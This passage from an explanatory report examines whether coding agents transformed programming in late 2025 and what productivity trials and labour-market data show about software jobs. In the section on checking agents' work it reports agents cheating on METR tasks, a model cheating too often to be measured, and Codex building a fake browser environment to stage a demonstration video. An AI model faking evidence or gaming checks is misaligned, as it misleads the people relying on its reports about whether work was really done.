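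The claim that coding agents "basically didn't work before December" is too strong for programmers in general, since Ronacher was already working almost hands-off with Claude Code in June. It is more accurate for people like Willison, who had tried agents, found them not quite good enough and gone back to them at the end of the year. He says that he and many others experimented with agents over the December holidays and were ready to use them for real work in January. That delay would make people remember the change as more sudden than the improvement in the models actually was.

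### Did agents make programmers faster?

METR also ran the best-known trial of AI tools for programmers. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Dubach (2026) notes that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

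One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, a project to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. People who know a large, unusual code base well have less to gain from a tool that starts without that knowledge each time. Karpathy had the same problem with nanochat.

The result is now out of date. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant couldn't remember whether they had been using agents at all when the study began, and found the models of a few months later far more capable. The trial is still good evidence that programmers can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them, and this applies to everyone who has described December from memory, including Karpathy.

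METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results on 24 February, the day before Karpathy's post. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR gives only one estimate per group for the whole period, so the trial can't show whether anything changed in December.

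METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One admitted to avoiding any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, though such tasks would have raised the average. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI.

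A smaller problem was that METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken when they did something else while the agent worked. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimate, but can't tell how much larger.

People turned down paid work on their own projects because they would have had to do half of it without AI. Giving up that pay is stronger evidence that they value agents than praising them on X. But people can also dislike working without a tool that saves them effort but no time. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

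Some posts misreported this study too, claiming that it showed an 18% productivity boost (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). The figure comes from ten people, and METR had published it with reasons not to trust it.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) later tried to estimate what the missing developers and tasks might have added. It deliberately assumed high speedups for them and arrived at an overall speedup of about 20%. The author doesn't offer this as a best guess, and a few very enthusiastic developers could have benefited far more than any who stayed in the trial.

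In May, METR wrote that the most relevant experiments, apart from its own two, dated from 2024 or earlier. The evidence for 2026 is mostly people's own estimates. In METR's survey, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by 1.4 to 2 times. To explain the gap, METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but doesn't matter much to the project. Karpathy's camera dashboard fits this description. An agent may have saved him a weekend of work, but he might never have built the dashboard without it.

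Respondents estimated the value of AI at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. That is a large increase in one year, but they made both estimates retrospectively in 2026. METR's staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

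Faster coding also has a limited effect on total development time. Dubach puts writing code at 25–35% of the work of developing software. If it is 30%, an agent that halves coding time shortens the whole job by 15%, and one that writes code instantly shortens it by 30%. Agents can also help with testing or planning, which would raise that 30% limit, but if their code takes longer to review, some of the saving is lost.

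### Checking what agents produce

METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automated tests do. A colleague might still reject code that passes its tests. Agents also cheat, and Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes.

Luu's account of his own work illustrates this. In the bug hunt of mid-2025, after several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, which showed the feature working before the change and broken after it. A busy programmer might have accepted the video, but Luu was suspicious enough to try the same thing by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the demonstration.

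Luu has used agents heavily since about November 2025, so his complaints about 2026 come from continued use. In June he still found that agents wrote poor tests unless someone directed them closely. He quotes Em Chu, a compiler engineer, who describes such tests as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". Luu noticed that the people who praise these tests most had usually done almost no testing before. Agents were also completely wrong about half the time when asked to explain when a bug had appeared. Making them run code to check their explanation removed most of the errors.

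Agents were worse at data analysis. Every agent's analysis that Luu had seen was wrong without a lot of guidance, including one which found that a single task was using 514% of the available resources. Agents still saved him an enormous amount of time. One analysis would have taken about two days by hand. He let an agent work on it in a loop and spent about five minutes correcting it over a few days. Every part he looked at was wrong until he corrected it. This only works for someone who can recognise a wrong answer quickly, and Luu thinks agents help experts more than beginners, as Karpathy had said in February.

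Luu responds to code that arrives faster than anyone can read it by relying less on review and much more on testing. He used to work at Centaur, a small chip designer that didn't review code by default. It kept about 1,000 machines running tests, most of them newly generated with random variations, and shipped fewer than one serious bug a year. Luu says the same approach has worked on every kind of software he has tried it on. But Centaur had about one test engineer for every designer, and a company that stops reviewing its agents' code without putting similar effort into testing would be copying only part of the method.

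His experiments also suggest that first impressions of a model can be unreliable. He gave the same small programming tasks to several models many times. On one task, runs of a single model typically varied by more than the difference between the averages of the best and worst set-ups. A programmer who tried a new model twice over Christmas could easily have had two lucky results, or two unlucky ones. Luck could explain some of the disagreement between programmers, though not why so many of them changed their minds in the same few weeks.

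### One step among several

By late 2026, the models that impressed Karpathy were several generations old. Willison now counts three turning points within a year. The one in November 2025 was followed by Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. Export controls made it unavailable after three days, and it returned on 1 July. With models of this class, he says, a person can set a goal, supply the right tools and let the agent solve the problem by brute force. He gave agents access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located the source of a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimetres.

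He places the third turning point in September and October, when models became good at 3D modelling and games. In a talk in late September, he reassured programmers that designing a fun game still needed a human. Within a month, he told Claude Opus 5.5 to make one of his games much more fun. The model tested and rebalanced the game for 12 hours, and he found the result deeply entertaining. He is still deciding whether Claude Fable 5.2 is a fourth turning point.

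These are one enthusiast's categories, and METR can no longer check them well. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR (2026) could not give a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested in June, because the model cheated so often. But METR's earlier estimates make December look less special. By those estimates, the time horizon more than doubled again between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, in under three months, although the intervals for those two models also overlap.

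The tasks that companies cite as examples have also become larger. In the video for its share offering, which Willison quotes, Anthropic said that moving its software to a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers months, and that its Mythos model had got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days, "with basically no human intervention". Anthropic chose this example while trying to sell shares, but the job is much larger than a home camera dashboard.

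Luu found that even the newer models still needed human direction. In late 2025 he used GPT-5.1 and 5.2 to build a program that plays the board game Azul better than the best people do. This took about five hours of his own time, and every approach the models suggested by themselves was bad. He later gave the same problem to Fable, which started with the same bad ideas but could work productively by itself after 15 to 20 corrections. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could not do this.

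## Have coding agents replaced software engineers?

Coding agents have not replaced software engineers. The United States had about 1.7 million software developers in 2025, and US employers advertised almost 15% more developer jobs in June 2026 than in February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code. New developers have fared much worse than experienced ones, and AI may be part of the reason. But their troubles began well before December 2025, so the agents that changed Karpathy's mind can't have started them.

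### Jobs and vacancies

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, the United States had 1,717,800 software developers in 2025, with median pay of $135,980. The agency expects their number to grow by 10% by 2035, compared with 3.5% for all jobs (*Employment Projections*, 2026). It expects companies to need more software for AI, robotics and security. The growth figures are forecasts, however, and the 2025 count covers a year in which Claude Opus 4.5 was on sale for only about five weeks.

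Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, points out that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that their average pay had risen slightly. According to ADP Research, part of the payroll company ADP, however, the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. The two comparisons cover different years and probably use different data. The decline ADP found came more than a year before Claude Code existed.

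In more recent data, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that US job postings for software developers rose by almost 15% between late February 2025 and June 2026, while postings for all jobs fell by 7%. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in the year to May 2026.

The increase started from a very low point. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025) shows that software postings more than doubled in the hiring boom that peaked in 2022, then fell to about 35% below their February 2020 level. After the rebound, they were still 27.5% below that level. A journalist could therefore use the same data to report accurately that developer vacancies were up 15%, down more than a quarter from February 2020, or down more than 60% from their 2022 peak.

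The rebound may have ended. In November, Rachitsky's *State of the tech job market* (2026) reported that demand for engineers at technology companies had stalled. But hiring stalled generally that month. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) notes that forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000 and points to high interest rates and inflation.

Agents did far more of the work over the same period. GitHub reported in October that agents were involved in one in three pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier, according to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026). If each pull request by an agent had replaced one by a person, employers would have had little reason to advertise more developer jobs.

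Comparable figures for India, where NewsX is based, are scarce, and Indeed's international comparison covers only developed economies. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT employer, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff. Its chief executive, K. Krithivasan, blamed a skills mismatch and denied that AI was the reason. The cuts also came before the agents Karpathy praised, so they can't support a headline about those agents.

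### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence about young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study that first appeared in August 2025 and now includes data to June 2026. The researchers used ADP's payroll records for a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, then tracked employment in each group by age from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

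Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers each category had at the start, exposed jobs now had 89 and the rest had 110, so the researchers say that young workers' employment in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be had it kept pace. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Overall employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed occupations.

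Software developers belong to the most exposed group. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the results monthly, showed in July 2026 that employment had fallen a lot among developers aged 22 to 25 and modestly among those slightly older, but had grown among the rest.

Firms did this mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, in highly exposed occupations as much as elsewhere. "Replaced" is therefore misleading for most of the young people affected, because they never had the job. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that employment in exposed occupations fell among workers under 30 without a rise in their unemployment, which suggests that fewer of them were entering those occupations.

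The press has had trouble describing the study. Tom's Hardware's *AI is eating entry-level coding and customer service roles* said in its headline that "junior job listings" had dropped 13%, but the researchers counted people on payrolls, not job listings. A Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times (2025) correctly referred to employment, but said that it had "dropped 13%" for beginners in the most exposed fields. The researchers calculated the 13% as a relative decline, after allowing for firm-wide changes, so employment itself need not have fallen by that much.

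*Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) used a database of nearly all online US vacancies and found that after ChatGPT's release, vacancies for junior developers fell by 14–15% relative to those for senior ones. Vacancies in mechanical engineering showed no such change. Employers mostly kept the same job titles and asked for more years of experience.

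### Did anything change after December?

There is no sign so far that the Stanford gap has started to widen faster, as it should have if the agents of late 2025 had suddenly made young workers unnecessary. The gap grew to 15% in the 32 months to July 2025, an average of about 5.6 percentage points a year. It then grew by four points in the next 11 months, or about 4.4 a year.

These are rough averages from rounded figures, and they cover every exposed occupation, from accounting to customer service, so they could hide a large effect on developers alone. Companies also take time to change their hiring plans, and the data end only six months after December. But the steady widening fits one or more older causes better than a sudden break.

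The timing also makes it harder to argue that AI started the decline. Westby and colleagues found that junior vacancies began to fall almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared, when it could not run code or edit a company's files. Some employers may have acted on what they expected AI to do. The decline may also have begun for another reason, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab says that declines before 2024 were probably not caused by AI.

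### What else could explain it?

Fortune (2026) reported in June that critics of the study have blamed interest rates, remote work and excessive hiring during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson answered, "Whatever it is, it's not going away."

His team tested several of these explanations. Software companies often depend on investors' money, which becomes scarcer when interest rates rise. But adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates only narrowed the gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

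Remote work could hurt beginners because they learn less without colleagues nearby, and it makes jobs easier to outsource. Fortune (2026) cites a New York Fed study that attributes much of the rise in youth unemployment to remote work. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern in AI-exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as receptionist and bank teller.

A US tax rule may also have reduced developer vacancies. Until 2022, a company could deduct its developers' salaries from its taxable profits in the year it paid them. After that it had to spread the deduction over five years, or fifteen for work done abroad. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on American developers could deduct only a tenth of their pay in the first year, so it owed tax on $900,000 it had already spent. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025,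 which may have helped the rebound in vacancies that Indeed dates from the launch of Claude Code.

The Stanford researchers answer this objection by removing technology firms and computer occupations from their data. The gap remains, so the tax rule can't explain the whole pattern. But data without developers can't show why fewer young developers have jobs. Taxes, outsourcing and the end of the pandemic boom could all matter more for them than for accountants. Coding agents also can't be the main cause of the gap across occupations, since it appears in ones where few people write code.

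Adjusting for education weakens the result most. Exposed jobs usually require a degree, and when the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap falls from 18 points to 9. In another version of the sample, it falls from 19 to 6, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt recent graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the written, teachable knowledge that graduates bring to their first jobs, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

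The payroll sample may also exaggerate how much the gap between the most and least exposed young workers has grown. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap grew by 13.2 points in ADP's records but by only 2.2 points in a large government survey, and the survey estimate's uncertainty range includes zero. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses another household survey and finds a later result compatible in size with the Stanford one, although the definitions and timing differ.

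In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the new version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say they can't yet tell whether AI caused the gap. But the rival explanations don't predict one of their findings, that young workers lost ground mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, and not where people use it to help with their own work.

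### Anthropic's study and its headline

In March 2026, two economists at Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory, published *Labor market impacts of AI*, which measured each occupation's exposure to AI partly by what people used Claude for. They found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release. Hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 into these occupations had slowed by 14% relative to others, but they called this "barely statistically significant". Some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs or chosen other careers.

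Anthropic sells the technology, and a finding of either a large effect on jobs or a reassuringly small one could suit it. TechInformed reported that the paper also needed a correction within three days because the labels for the two groups in one chart were swapped.

Fortune's headline on the study was more alarming than the study's results. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*, reported the study the day after its publication, and the headline continued, "A 'Great Recession for white-collar workers' is absolutely possible". NewsX published its Karpathy headline one day later. Both headlines described a possible future and left out what their sources had said about the present.

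### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

US employers gave AI as the reason for about 55,000 of the roughly 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced layoffs. The figures cover all kinds of work and rely on the reasons employers give.

Employers have reasons to attribute layoffs to AI. Investors would rather hear that a company has become more efficient than that it hired too many people in 2021 or is losing customers. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI chips and data centres, in which case AI is the reason for the layoffs even if it hasn't taken over the work. When Amazon announced 14,000 office job cuts in October 2025, its memo to staff discussed how transformative AI was. Days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the cuts were about culture and not really about AI, "not right now at least".

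The count could also be too low. A company that wants to avoid bad publicity can call the same layoffs a restructuring, and a company that stops recruiting graduates isn't counted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one study with suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed graduates in California, which differs from what they found in their own data.

### When does cheaper software create jobs?

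Karpathy was cautiously optimistic in March because he expected cheaper software to increase demand. That creates jobs only if output grows enough to offset the labour that agents save. The number of developers equals the amount of software produced multiplied by the labour each unit takes, so if agents halve the labour per unit, output has to more than double before employment rises. In general, if they save a share *s* of the labour per unit, output has to grow by more than *s*/(1 − *s*).

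| Labour saved per unit | Growth in output needed to keep the same number of developers |
|---|---|
| 15% | 18% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

The first row roughly matches a case where writing code is 30% of the work and agents halve the time it takes. Demand could easily grow by 18%, but the last row would require ten times as much software. Agents could therefore add jobs in their early years and remove them later, even if people like software as much as before.

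Suppose developers' labour makes up 60% of what a customer pays, and the rest goes on sales, servers and profit. Halving the labour lowers the price by only 30%, and sales have to double at that price to keep the total amount of developer work the same. This requires an elasticity of about 1.9, meaning that each 1% off the price increases sales by nearly 2%. If the company keeps the savings as profit, the price doesn't fall and the argument fails.

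For experienced developers, the job market up to mid-2026 fits Karpathy's optimism reasonably well, since vacancies grew while agents spread. Indeed's researchers consider the coincidence hard to ignore but don't claim that agents caused the growth. Supporting his argument would require knowing how much more software customers are buying, which nobody has measured. A rise in pull requests is a poor substitute because agents also produce code that nobody wanted.

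### What happened to the bank tellers

Karpathy's cash machine example is accurate only for the machine's first few decades. In *Toil and Technology*, the economist James Bessen (2015) found that the average urban bank branch in the United States needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in cities.

By the formula above, a 35% saving in labour requires 54% more branches to keep the same number of tellers. On these rounded figures, the new urban branches made up for most of the lost jobs but not all. The total number of tellers still grew slowly. Cash machines weren't the only cause of this growth, because the government had also made it easier for banks to open branches in other states.

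Teller employment then stopped growing, and the number of tellers in the country fell from around 600,000 in the late 2000s to roughly 350,000 by the early 2020s. Cash machines had taken over one task inside the branch, but once customers started to bank on their computers and phones, they no longer needed to visit a branch.

Software could follow either path. An agent that writes code for a team of engineers resembles the cash machine, since the team must still decide what to build and answer for the result. An agent that makes an app directly for a customer, as Dobby did in Karpathy's house, is closer to the phone. The growth in senior vacancies suggests that most companies were still using agents in the first way in 2026. But the number of tellers grew for decades before it fell, so one year of growth in senior vacancies is weak evidence about the next ten years.

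### Who will train the experts?

Karpathy thought that deep expertise might become more valuable, and employers seem to agree. *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that job postings for entry-level developers fell by 27% in four years while senior developers' pay jumped. The fall looks larger because it is measured from near the peak of the hiring boom, but the difference between the two groups matches the other evidence.

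This creates a problem for training new developers, who traditionally learn from their mistakes while fixing small bugs, writing tests and building simple pages. Agents are good at these tasks because a computer can check the results. But the person who reviews an agent's work needs to notice problems that the tests don't cover, which people usually learn to do by making similar mistakes themselves. In menugen, for example, payments depended on matching email addresses.

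Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results, that AI may replace textbook knowledge and make knowledge from experience more useful. In their data, jobs that rely on experience grew faster for older workers, even after adjusting for education. The corresponding result for textbook knowledge and young workers disappeared after the same adjustment, so only the part of the explanation about experience has good support.

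Individual companies also have little incentive to solve the problem. Suppose a beginner costs a company $60,000 in senior colleagues' time before becoming fully productive. The beginner's simple work used to offset some of this cost. If an agent now does that work for a small subscription, the company bears nearly the whole cost, and a rival can hire the trained developer away two years later. Each company does better by recruiting experienced developers, even though someone has to train them first.

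The shortage may correct itself. If experienced developers become expensive enough, training beginners will be profitable again, perhaps with contracts that discourage them from leaving early. Beginners can also ask an agent to explain unfamiliar code at any hour, which they couldn't ask of most senior colleagues. Agents may also improve so much that companies need fewer experts to review their work, which would solve the training problem but also make the NewsX headline true.

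None of this can show up in employment data yet, because someone who failed to get a first job in 2023, at 22, would not have become a senior developer until around the end of the decade.

### Fewer computer science students

Students have already started to avoid computer science. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, 2026) reports National Student Clearinghouse figures showing that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026. Over two years, enrolment fell by 18% in undergraduate programmes and 27% in graduate programmes. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so a general shortage of students can't explain the fall.

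The headline attributes the fall to AI, but enrolment records don't show why students chose a subject. A student who reads that graduates can't find programming jobs has good reason to study something else, whether AI, interest rates or the end of a boom caused the shortage of jobs. The larger fall in graduate enrolment may have a separate cause. Graduate programmes depend heavily on students from India and other countries, who also have to consider whether they can get a visa and work in the United States afterwards.

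There is little direct evidence about motives. The small survey of anxious computer science students included only people who had already chosen the subject. The registered trial on AI and career choice could provide better evidence, but it was still running in early December.

The students who stayed away this autumn would mostly have graduated in 2030. Fewer graduates would mean less competition for the remaining entry-level jobs, but companies that want beginners again by then may struggle to find them.
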